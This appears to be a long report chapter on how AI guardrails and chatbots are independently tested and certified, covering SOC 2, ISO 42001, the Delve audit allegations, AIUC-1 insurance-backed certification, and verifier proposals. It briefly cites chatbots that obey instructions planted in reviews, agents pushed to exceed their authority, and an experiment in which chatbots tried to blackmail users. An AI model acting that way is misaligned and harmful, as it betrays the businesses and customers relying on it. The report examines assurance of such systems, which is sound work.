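CAISI and FAR.AI didn't need permission to test DeepSeek's models, because anyone can download them. Testers of other products often do, because some software licences forbid customers to publish test results without the maker's consent. Lawyers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after the computer scientist David DeWitt. Oracle added one to its licence after his 1983 comparison of databases made its product look slow. In 2003 a New York court barred the owner of the antivirus maker McAfee from using a clause that prohibited reviews and published benchmarks, because it misled customers, but the ruling didn't outlaw such clauses everywhere. Amazon's cloud terms allow customers to publish benchmarks if they disclose enough for others to repeat the test, and in return Amazon may test the customers' own products.

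The usual obstacle to independent testing of AI models is a ban on bypassing their safeguards, which is what a jailbreak test does. A company can close the account of a tester who breaks this rule. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith. Companies have a reason for the ban, since a researcher's attempts can look the same to them as a criminal's. The proposal addresses this by having researchers follow set rules on disclosing their findings.

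A vendor can also stop a test by switching off a product that runs on its own servers. NSS Labs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, written before the laboratory closed, mentions tests left unfinished because a vendor had disabled the product. Most guardrails run in the vendor's cloud, so their vendors could do the same.

The earlier NSS Labs charged vendors nothing for its group tests, and if a vendor declined to take part, NSS Labs could buy the product and test it anyway. In February 2017 CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS Labs from publishing a test of its Falcon software. CrowdStrike had paid for private tests, considered them badly run, and argued that NSS Labs had then obtained the software through a reseller in breach of its terms. The judge refused, and NSS Labs published an unfavourable rating. When the two companies settled in May 2019, NSS Labs retracted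 the result, saying that its test was incomplete and that it had not properly switched on the product's preventive features.

The retraction may reflect a real testing error or the pressure of the lawsuit. If NSS Labs did set the product up wrongly, CrowdStrike was right to object, and letting vendors check the settings, as SecureIQLab's plan does, is worth the risk of bias. But two years of litigation are expensive for a small laboratory, and a settlement doesn't establish what an independent retest would have found. Any laboratory thinking of testing a guardrail against its maker's wishes has to budget for legal costs.

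NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO in 2018, alleging that the vendors had agreed through AMTSO to boycott laboratories that didn't follow its standard. AMTSO, whose members include both vendors and testers, denied this, and NSS Labs later dropped the case. SecureIQLab follows the AMTSO standard, which requires a laboratory to announce a public test, treat all products equally and disclose who paid. These rules are sensible and benefit buyers, though vendors helped to write them.

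Vendors can also move to a test they prefer. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos joined a programme run by the British laboratory SE Labs in September 2026, while the evaluations run by MITRE, an American non-profit, were changing. The new programme may be better, but vendors can also leave any laboratory that depends on them to take part.

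Governments face a similar limit. The British institute and CAISI test many closed models before release because the developers agree to it, and a developer that disliked the reports could stop cooperating. When the British institute published results for five models in May 2024, it replaced their names with colours. A buyer could learn that all five were easy to jailbreak, but not whether one of them was the model behind the shop's chatbot. Public results are therefore most complete for models that anyone can download, and a closed model with no published government test may have done well, done badly or never been tested.

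## SOC 2 and ISO 42001 certificates, and the Delve case

Few independent attack tests of commercial AI products exist, so suppliers often send customers other evidence to reassure them. Suppose the furniture shop rents its chatbot from a small software company and asks whether the product is secure. The company may send a SOC 2 report, which is an auditor's opinion on how it protects its customers' data, or a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Neither is a full assessment of the product's security.

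### How a company gets a SOC 2 report

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company chooses which of the five to include. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki objects to "SOC certification" badges because they imply that every holder went through the same examination.

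The company also decides which of its systems the report will cover and describes them. It lists its controls, the measures it relies on, which might include checking new employees' backgrounds or limiting who can open the customer database. It then hires a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs). In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. If 40 people joined the company in that time, the auditor might ask to see the background checks for ten of them.

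In *Delve*, an anonymous post accusing a start-up of faking such reports, DeepDelver (2026) explains who should write each part. The auditor writes the opinion at the front. The company signs a statement that its claims are accurate, and describes its systems. In the longest part, the company supplies the list of controls, but the auditor has to devise the tests and write the results.

Pawlicki says that a SOC 2 report offers the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts, and that state law allows only licensed CPAs to sign one. State boards of accountancy issue the licences, and other accountants inspect samples of each firm's work in a process called peer review.

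### How a company gets an ISO 42001 certificate

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", the policies and routines a company uses to run its AI work. The company has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and have its managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out.

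A company seeking an ISO 42001 certificate hires a private certification body, because ISO does not issue certificates itself. The body's auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and sample records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, may have checked that the certification body is competent and impartial, but accreditation is generally voluntary, and unaccredited firms can also sell certificates.

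| | SOC 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | AICPA | ISO and IEC |
| Who chooses the scope | The company | The company |
| Who supplies the evidence | The company, often through compliance software | The company |
| Who signs | A licensed CPA firm | A certification body |
| Who oversees the signer | State accountancy boards and peer reviewers | An accreditation body, if the certifier has accreditation |
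| What the customer sees | A confidential report with controls, tests and results | A short certificate stating the scope |

### What the documents leave out

A supplier could hold both a SOC 2 report and an ISO 42001 certificate and still sell a chatbot that obeys instructions planted in a review. Suppose one of its controls requires red-teaming the chatbot every quarter. The auditor would ask for the four test reports and check that staff handled the findings as company policy requires. Even if the attacks succeeded 80 percent of the time in every report, the control could still pass, as long as someone recorded the result and a manager accepted the risk.

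Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately, comes closest to covering a chatbot's answers, but the company can leave it out of its SOC 2 report. A guardrail vendor's SOC 2 report is useful because the guardrail reads everything the shop's customers type, and the shop should want to know how the vendor stores those messages. The report won't give the guardrail's detection rate. AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents, does require attack tests.

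An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also doesn't count as conformity under the EU AI Act. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that meets harmonised standards is presumed to conform to the requirements those standards cover, provided the EU has published the standards' references in its Official Journal. Harmonised standards are European standards adopted at the European Commission's request. ISO and IEC wrote 42001 for worldwide use before the Act became law, and the European standards bodies have drafted a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management that the Act requires. A company with the ISO certificate may have already done some of the paperwork, but it still has to show that its product meets the Act's requirements.

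### Reports in days

A SOC 2 examination used to involve months of collecting screenshots and spreadsheets. Dozens of software companies now sell tools that pull the evidence directly from a client's systems, which saves work for the client and the auditor. Some promise a finished report within weeks or even hours. These companies aren't CPA firms and cannot sign the report, so they send their clients to accountants who can.

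*Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) reports warnings from several auditors that a few small firms might be signing large numbers of reports this way. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said you could compare any five of their reports and find them "all exactly the same", with a different logo. These auditors compete with the cheap firms, and the article gives no count of template reports. The tool vendors replied that they make SOC 2 more accessible. A month later, someone published several hundred reports, which made such a comparison possible.

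### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023 to automate this paperwork. It went through the start-up programme Y Combinator, raised $32 million in July 2025 and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. In late December 2025 an anonymous emailer told hundreds of its clients that a public spreadsheet linked to their confidential audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, acknowledged the leak and blamed human error, but said that the exposed document linked to draft reports and that the fraud claims were false.

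DeepDelver's post followed on 19 March 2026. The writer claims to work for a former Delve client and to have investigated with people at other clients. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, 493 of which shared a clumsy sentence about security software on staff computers. Corporate Compliance Insights and others reported this as 493 "nearly identical" reports, but DeepDelver's counts cover only three sentences, and the other two appeared in 492 and 493 reports. Shared sentences are weak evidence of fraud, because a company may use a template to describe its own systems. WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, claims in *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* that 259 companies had the same gibberish, such as "sdf", as test data. DeepDelver found gibberish only in some spreadsheet rows that look like trials of the software.

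The evidence about the auditors' own part of the reports is stronger. DeepDelver found the same tests and conclusions in all 259 Type II reports. Each one stated that the auditor could not test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left during the period. If every company had a 90 percent chance of losing no customers in three months, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be about 1 in 700 billion. Even at 99 percent, it would be about 7 percent. The reports also contain three more conclusions of this kind, and the one about security incidents is missing the same word in every report.

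Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had signed them or described its business. If that is right, somebody wrote the verdict before the auditor could have known what the client did.

All the leaked files were drafts, and Delve told a client that a draft is only a starting point, according to DeepDelver. An auditor could in principle have done real tests afterwards and rewritten the results. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports, showing two clients as examples, and found that only the auditor's digital signature had been added. DeepDelver says the same is true of the other clients. An outsider could test that claim by comparing the drafts and final reports of 20 randomly chosen clients.

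DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and let clients publish a web page listing security measures before they had done any work. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver repeats an allegation that 321 of 322 such pages were identical, but notes that he hasn't verified the claims.

### Delve's defence

Delve called the allegations misleading within days and published a longer response in early April. Infinity Compliance quotes the response's central point: "We have never signed an audit report." Delve says that independent, licensed auditors issue every final report and that any similarities come from standard industry templates.

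Delve's statement about signatures doesn't contradict the accusation that Delve wrote the conclusions and the auditors signed them without doing the work. Templates could explain why hundreds of companies describe their firewalls in the same words, but not why auditors would find that none of 259 companies had lost a customer. The auditors' working papers, which should record what they sampled and when, would settle much of the dispute, but none seem to have become public.

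Delve also accused a "malicious actor" of buying its product under false pretences and taking internal data. That may be true, and it would matter in a lawsuit over the leak, but it wouldn't change the contents of the reports. DeepDelver's anonymity is a weakness, because readers cannot check whether the writer was a client or a competitor. But DeepDelver admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when a customer received false answers, which a competitor inventing a story would have had little reason to include.

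### What happened next

Delve clients Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced moves to rival platforms, according to Inc. LiteLLM, a Delve client whose software connects applications to AI models, also moved. In an undated notice, *LiteLLM + Vanta*, its chief executive, Dholakia, said the company would redo its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 work with Vanta, a Delve competitor, and was looking for independent auditors. ISO 27001 is an older standard for managing information security. The notice doesn't mention Delve.

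Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory in early April. Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar confirmed that the companies had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment in Delve, then restored the main one. Delve offered its clients free new audits. These are signs of a damaged reputation, but they don't establish that the reports were false.

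A lawsuit is more likely to bring out the evidence. WeMoral reports that a class action naming Delve was filed in a federal court in California on 21 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a proposed class action by five job applicants and workers, who say that the recruiting company Mercor and its vendors Delve and LiteLLM negligently failed to protect their personal data. According to *Mercor Data Breach*, by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Hausfeld, the breach reportedly began with a compromise of LiteLLM's software. Even if Delve's reports were worthless, the plaintiffs would still have to show that a proper audit would have made a difference, and a careful SOC 2 examination might not have stopped such an attack.

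No regulator, prosecutor or state accountancy board seems to have announced action against Delve or its auditors. The AICPA has responded in general terms, saying in the Journal of Accountancy article *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that an audit firm whose engagements have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests has not followed professional standards. The article doesn't name Delve.

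### Why nobody noticed

Companies usually buy SOC 2 reports to close sales. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's employer $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000 after the employer mentioned a competitor. Delve added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which security experts try to break into a client's systems. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid the experts $30 an hour. According to the post, the test never took place, and Delve said an automated scan would be enough.

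The auditor also has a reason to please the tool vendor, which may send it most of its clients. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists contract terms that can threaten an auditor's independence, such as letting the vendor set the audit fee or deadline. Some terms require the auditor to pay the vendor for access to the evidence. In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The arrangement here goes further, because a third company can decide how much work the auditor can do.

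The customer who relies on the report sees none of this. The furniture shop would receive one report from its chatbot supplier, and a template report can look competent until someone compares it with another. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so few readers have several from the same auditor. The 494 reports in this case could be compared only because they were leaked.

DeepDelver's employer lost several deals when customers wanted to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment. But other buyers never opened the report, and as long as enough of them accept it unread, a cheap report wins nearly as many sales as a careful one. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if a report turns out to be false, the companies that relied on it may bear the consequences.

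### Peer review and accreditation

An accounting firm normally undergoes peer review every three years. It chooses its own reviewer, and the AICPA (2025) publishes guidance on how to choose one. The AICPA says reviewers must include SOC 2 work in their sample if the firm does any. But Pearlman points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. A firm that signed 20 reports a week could issue about 1,560 before anybody inspected one.

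Reviewers could also miss the problem by looking at a single file, which the AICPA now says is often not enough. In a May 2026 alert, it tells them to look for unreasonable timelines and signs of heavy reliance on a vendor's platform. If they find either, they may compare about five reports from different partners. If 30 percent of a firm's reports came from a template, five reports picked at random would include at least two templated ones about 47 percent of the time. If half did, the figure would be 81 percent. A single report would reveal the copying only if the reviewer noticed that it didn't fit the client.

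It isn't clear whether the firms that signed Delve's reports had ever been peer-reviewed, so we can't yet tell whether peer review failed here or had not begun. Clients could have checked the firms' peer review records. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026), who works for Secureframe, another Delve competitor, collected 24,041 such records and matched them to 261 SOC 2 audit firms. State boards can take away a firm's licence, but they depend heavily on complaints. A client happy with its quick report has no reason to complain, and its customers don't know that anything is wrong.

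The equivalent safeguard for ISO certificates is oversight by an accreditation body, which may never have applied here. The leak included 81 forms for ISO 27001, and Inc. reports an allegation that unaccredited overseas firms did the certification. The allegations do not concern ISO 42001, but its certificates come from the same kind of certification body, so a buyer should ask which accreditation body approved the certifier and confirm the approval with that body.

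None of these overseers supervises the software company that sells the package. The AICPA can discipline its members, and it holds them responsible for misleading promises that a vendor makes on their behalf, such as a guaranteed clean audit. But if an auditor refuses such terms, the vendor can send its clients to another.

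## AIUC-1: a certificate for AI agents tied to insurance

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, requires the attack tests that SOC 2 and ISO 42001 leave out. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in July 2025 with a plan to insure the agents that pass.

*Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC started with $15 million from investors led by former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman. Co-founder Rune Kvist was Anthropic's first product hire, and co-founder Rajiv Dattani worked on insurance at the consultancy McKinsey before helping to run METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They argue that businesses hold back from using agents because they cannot judge the risk, and that standards, audits and insurance together would let them judge it.

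### From scope to certificate

Suppose the software company behind the furniture shop's chatbot wants an AIUC-1 certificate for a version that can issue refunds. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* counts 51 requirements, divided into 130 controls. Half the controls are mandatory and half are optional, depending on what the agent does. They cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society, which concerns misuse that could harm the public, such as cyberattacks.

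AIUC wrote its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The paper's example is an unauthorised refund. The controls limit which tools the agent may use, cap the rate or size of transactions and log every tool call. A company can add human approval for sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. For the furniture shop, this is more useful than knowing that the supplier has a refund policy.

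The supplier first decides which agent to certify. AIUC compares the agent with the requirements, helps the supplier fix any gaps and then attacks the agent in production, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). The supplier also chooses an AIUC-accredited auditor, who reviews policies, settings, code and logs, and writes a report. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC, Kvist broadly confirmed that prices range from five to six figures.

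Accounts differ on who makes the final decision. Limebear, who writes for the certified company ElevenLabs, says the auditor does, and Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* also assigns the attack tests to the auditor. But two audit firms, Schellman (2026) and Sensiba in *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, report that AIUC issues the certificate, and Schellman adds that AIUC runs the technical tests.

AIUC builds its tests from a database of incidents. Kvist gave the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy. The database also includes research results, such as an experiment in which chatbots tried to blackmail users. AIUC uses the database to list the harms to look for and the ways an attacker might cause them, then specifies safeguards and tests for each.

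AIUC usually tests in several rounds. Kvist said the first can find failure rates of up to 25 percent for certain attacks, and that the rates often drop by 90 percent after the tested company adds filters or monitoring, which would turn 25 percent into 2.5 percent. If the later rounds reuse the same attacks, some of the improvement may come from blocking those particular attacks. The podcast's host raised this problem, citing the study of adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues. Kvist replied that there was no neat rule for when to stop, and that it depended on how much assurance the market wanted and would pay for. But the tested company pays, not the customers who need the assurance.

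A certificate lasts 12 months, with attack tests every quarter and a new audit at the end of the year. Quarterly testing is better than an annual review because attacks and models change quickly, but a supplier could still switch to another model the day after a test. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that agents should be reassessed after material changes to their model, instructions, tools or permissions. Mindgard, which sells testing that companies could use between rounds, notes that AIUC has not published a procedure for agents that fail a quarterly test.

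### What ElevenLabs' certificate reveals

ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices and a platform for businesses to build voice agents. AIUC's press release *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (11 February 2026) announced ElevenLabs' certificate and a policy backed by "leading insurers". The policy can cover, for example, losses from an agent that gives a customer incorrect information. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, reports that it can also cover data leaks and unauthorised advice. Companies name their top three to five risks and buy cover for those.

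ElevenLabs says that the agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories and that the tests confirmed their "robustness for enterprise deployment". Neither company's announcement gives the number of failures, the pass mark, the names of the insurers, or the price and limits of the policy.

Disclosure may matter more to AIUC than a pass mark. Kvist said the standard is largely about disclosure, because a hospital and a retailer will accept different risks. Certified companies receive a report with a full breakdown of the results, which a large customer can ask to see. Somebody who sees only the badge learns that the agent passed, but not how well it did. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC suggests that the evidence for high-risk systems include the test methods, acceptance criteria, limitations and results.

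The number of tests is also weak evidence by itself. Spread evenly, 5,835 tests would give about 417 per category. If an agent failed none of the 417, its true failure rate on attacks in that category would probably be below 0.7 percent. But Mindgard explains that a count like this includes many versions of the same attack, such as one planted instruction in several languages. If every attack had 20 versions that always succeeded or failed together, each category would contain only about 21 independent tests, and an agent that passed them all could plausibly still have a true failure rate as high as 13 percent.

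It is also unclear how far the result applies to ElevenLabs' customers, who have deployed more than three million agents on its platform. Each customer writes its own instructions and connects its own tools. ElevenLabs says that agents built on the platform are "up to 75%" of the way to certification, which implies that they still need their own tests. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, got a separate certificate for its voice agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that testing an underlying model cannot establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled, and much the same applies to testing a platform.

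AIUC's press release nevertheless describes the insurance as covering agents deployed by ElevenLabs' customers. A business on the platform would have to read the policy to find out whether it covers an agent that nobody has tested separately.

### New auditors, money and partners in 2026

Schellman became the first authorised auditor on 3 February 2026. Sensiba, another accounting firm, received provisional accreditation in the summer and full accreditation in November. In between, AIUC watched it audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service (Sensiba (2026)). Watching an audit is a better check than reading a firm's application, but so few firms are accredited so far that there is little basis for comparing their work.

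AIUC has raised another $40 million, according to a post of 22 September that does not name the investors (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). Its customers now include KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, which has a certificate for an AI product of its own.

On 30 June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies already in its public registry of security credentials could add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. This makes certificates easier to find but does not add a second test, because the mark depends on AIUC's certificate. The Alliance is itself one of the organisations that contribute to the standard.

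The partnership with AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, could matter more. Bramwell (2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*) reported on 19 October that AICPA and AIUC describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. AICPA could bring its experience of peer review to AIUC-1, although peer review did not uncover the problems alleged at Delve.

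The partnership would make the certificate more independent if AICPA took over accrediting the auditors, inspecting their files or hearing complaints about certificates. On 4 November, 16 days after the announcement, Sensiba still described AIUC as "the accrediting body", so AIUC was still accrediting auditors, at least in Sensiba's case.

### One company in most of the roles

Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who teaches at the SANS Institute, raises three objections in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so vendors have wide discretion over what they submit for testing, including which tools and data the test covers. Vendors also choose their auditors, who compete for repeat business. The third objection, which Zeltser considers the most serious, is that AIUC holds most of the other roles. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack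 Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step.

| Role | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with outside advisers |
| Accrediting auditors | AIUC |
| Helping the company fix gaps | AIUC |
| Attacking the agent | AIUC |
| Reviewing evidence and writing the report | An accredited auditor chosen by the company |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Designing and pricing the insurance | AIUC |
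| Paying claims | Partner insurers |

The scope problem looks fixable. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposes a definition of an AI agent and lists what an assessment should cover, including model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and connected systems. If certificates included all this, it would be much harder for a vendor to present its safest agent as typical.

The conflicts between roles are harder to remove. AIUC helps a company close its gaps and then tests whether they are closed, so a bad result partly reflects on its own advice. Schellman, the auditor, stresses that it only assesses and does not consult, but that limit does not apply to AIUC. AIUC also earns more as more companies adopt the certificate, which gives it a reason to keep the requirements within their reach.

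The advisers also have commercial interests. ElevenLabs helps to shape the requirements for voice agents. Dattani said that AIUC takes advice from people who build safeguards commercially, and named Gray Swan, which sells a guardrail, among its sources. Cisco, which also sells a guardrail, is a contributor. Gray Swan and Cisco know the subject well, but they would gain from a standard that led companies to buy more guardrails.

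One advantage of combining the roles is that a company with both the test results and the insurance claims can learn which tests predicted claims and revise the standard accordingly. Separate testers and insurers would have to agree to share that information.

### Who pays when a certified agent fails

Kvist, one of AIUC's founders, has responded to the comparison with issuer-pays credit ratings. He argues that Moody's had no direct financial stake in its ratings being right, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game" because it would bear losses if it certified dangerous agents.

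However, other companies pay the claims. Dattani said in November 2025 that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells insurance on behalf of insurers. The insurers would pay AIUC according to their profit on the policies, so AIUC would earn little or nothing after large losses. TBPN Digest confirmed in February 2026 that traditional insurers held the risk. Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, identifies Beazley as one of them. According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC claimed that its policies covered losses of up to $50 million.

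AIUC therefore has a stake, but a smaller one than an insurer's. The actual terms are not public, so suppose that 100 companies each pay AIUC $50,000 a year for a certificate, and 20 of them also buy insurance for $100,000 each. Suppose also that the insurers pay AIUC $400,000 in a year without a large claim and nothing in a year with one. A $10 million claim would then cost the insurers $8 million after premiums. AIUC would lose $400,000 but still have $5 million from certificates.

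Suppose another company with a weak agent applies for a certificate and insurance. Its certificate fee is worth $50,000 to AIUC. On this year's income alone, AIUC gains by accepting the company unless this raises the chance of losing the $400,000 by more than 12.5 percentage points. An insurer that collects $100,000 against a possible $10 million claim loses money, on average, if the chance of a claim is above 1 percent. AIUC would therefore gain from accepting many applicants that the insurer ought to refuse. If the company bought only the certificate, which it can do, AIUC's insurance income would not be at risk.

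Kvist also made a stronger argument, that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses and put it out of business. That would cost AIUC far more than a year's commission, and it could happen fairly soon if AIUC's tests were very lenient. If each of 20 insured companies had an independent 5 percent chance of a large claim every year, the insurers would have only about a 5 percent chance of going three years without one. If each company had a 1 percent chance, the insurers would have about a 55 percent chance of going three years without a large claim.

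Insurers also have no reason to worry about harms that their policies exclude, or about the part of a loss above the policy limit. Dattani expects much wider demand for testing than for insurance, so many of the certificates may never be backed by an insurer. In the founders' historical examples, insurers funded the laboratory that tested electrical goods, and Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company inspected the houses it covered. Companies that want an AIUC-1 certificate, however, pay the tester themselves.

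### Licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance

Several American proposals would give private testers an official role, mostly in overseeing the developers of the most powerful models. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a common version, in which a government sets safety outcomes and licenses "independent verification organizations" that compete to certify developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball have each developed their own versions, and the non-profit Fathom has turned Ball's into model legislation.

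The bills differ in what a developer gets. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met a private organisation's standards. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

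Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do and can update their standards faster. LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, as they do with AIUC-1. It prefers compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would risk their own capital on the risk assessments.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Main cost of being too lenient |
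|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | The company seeking the certificate | AIUC may lose commission and its insurance partners |
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer | The verifier may lose its licence |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, or the insurer assesses the risk itself | The insurer pays the claims |

A developer could still shop around for an undemanding insurer, but that insurer would have to pay for losses it misjudged. Compulsory insurance also stops the riskiest developers from avoiding scrutiny by going uninsured. This arrangement addresses the conflict of interest better than a licence alone, because a government may take years to notice a careless verifier and may be reluctant to remove one.

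Compulsory insurance works only if courts make developers pay for the harm they cause and policies are large enough for the insurer to care about the worst outcomes. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses the same amount in a $50 million disaster as in a $5 billion one. Kvist points to nuclear power, where American law requires plant operators to carry insurance and the government takes on losses above a cap. That arrangement keeps insurers involved in safety but leaves the public with the largest risks, which are the main concern with the most powerful models.

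Insurers may also be unwilling to offer cover. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, according to S&P Global, citing the Financial Times. If insurers don't offer enough cover, a legal requirement to buy it becomes in effect a ban, or lawmakers have to lower the required amount until it means little.

The two approaches could work together, with insurers hiring licensed verifiers. AIUC's founders favour market solutions, but Dattani criticised SB 813 for failing to make the companies that create a risk bear it. LawAI prefers insurance for much the same reason.

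### What a premium would need behind it

Neely writes that with this kind of insurance "the premium becomes the audit". This is true only if insurers can tell safe agents from dangerous ones and set premiums accordingly. A premium is roughly the chance of a claim multiplied by its average size, plus the insurer's costs and profit. Dattani proposes to estimate the chance and size of claims from attack tests, by asking what each failure would have cost in the real world.

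Insurers know what a data leak or a lawsuit tends to cost, but they know much less about how often agents will cause one. Attack tests don't measure how many people will attack an agent or how many ordinary conversations will go wrong.

Only experience can supply those numbers, and it takes a lot of it. Suppose 4 percent of companies without a certificate make a claim each year, and 2 percent of companies with one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of evidence, an insurer needs this many years of cover in each group:

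*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ at 0.04 and *p*₂ at 0.02, *n* is about 1,140. An insurer with 100 certified and 100 uncertified customers would need more than 11 years to collect enough data, and the agents would be very different by then.

The formula is also optimistic because it treats claims as independent. If 50 of the 100 certified companies build on the same model, a new jailbreak could produce 50 claims in a week. The average claim size is even harder to estimate, since a few very large losses may account for most of the total. Kvist admits that nobody yet knows what the largest losses will look like.

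Companies that seek a certificate may already be more careful, or may use agents for less dangerous work, so an insurer would also have to compare agents with similar numbers of conversations and similar powers, such as issuing refunds of similar size. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board lists measures of this kind, including the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make.

Data on smaller incidents could shorten the wait. Dattani says that many companies write off AI losses of a few thousand dollars, so insurers never see them. AIUC also recommends recording near misses, with the cause, the system's configuration and the control that prevented the damage. If minor incidents are 20 times as common as claims and follow the same pattern, they would provide useful evidence much earlier. Whether they follow the same pattern also needs checking, because the agents that most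 often give wrong delivery dates may not be the ones that leak customer data.

Current premiums are weak evidence of safety. According to TBPN Digest, AIUC expects to lose money at first while it gathers data, so an early premium may be low because AIUC and its partners want customers. The most useful thing AIUC could publish is anonymized data on how often agents with high and low failure rates in its tests later led to insurance claims.

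## How buyers weigh vendor evidence

Insurers may need ten years of claims to learn which tests predict losses, but a company that wants a guardrail this quarter has to decide without that data. Suppose the furniture shop has grown into a chain with a CISO and a procurement department, and wants a guardrail for its chatbot. It would draw up a shortlist, send the vendors a questionnaire, ask for certificates, try one or two products and sign a contract, with vendors supplying evidence at every stage.

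| Stage | What the vendor supplies | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | Briefings, demonstrations and customer references for analyst firms | The analysts, usually without attacking the product |
| Questionnaire | Written answers about policies and controls | The buyer's risk staff, mostly on paper |
| Certificates | A list of controls and the evidence for them | An auditor whom the vendor pays |
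| Trial | The settings, and often the test attacks | The buyer's engineers, if it has any |
| Contract | Promises about performance, changes and incidents | A court, after something has gone wrong |

### The shortlist

Many CISOs start with an analyst firm such as Gartner or Forrester. Both sell research to companies that buy technology and to companies that make it. Gartner's Magic Quadrant places vendors on a chart by "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision", and calls those in the top right corner Leaders. The Forrester Wave scores vendors on weighted criteria, so its ranking can depend on the weights. A guardrail company with a mediocre filter can do well in either if it has strong sales, a convincing plan and helpful customer support.

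Vendors pay both firms for research subscriptions, advice on products and marketing, the right to distribute favourable reports, and conference space, but neither firm charges for a place in a ranking. F5, for example, hosts NSS Labs' *AI security beyond the model*, a paper for guardrail buyers, on its website and twice interrupts the text with an invitation to meet F5's executives at Gartner's security summit in June 2026.

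The network company NetScout sued Gartner in 2014, alleging that Gartner favoured vendors that bought its services. Gartner denied this and won. In 2020 Connecticut's Supreme Court held that Gartner's ranking of vendors was an opinion protected by the First Amendment, so the court did not have to decide whether payment had influenced it.

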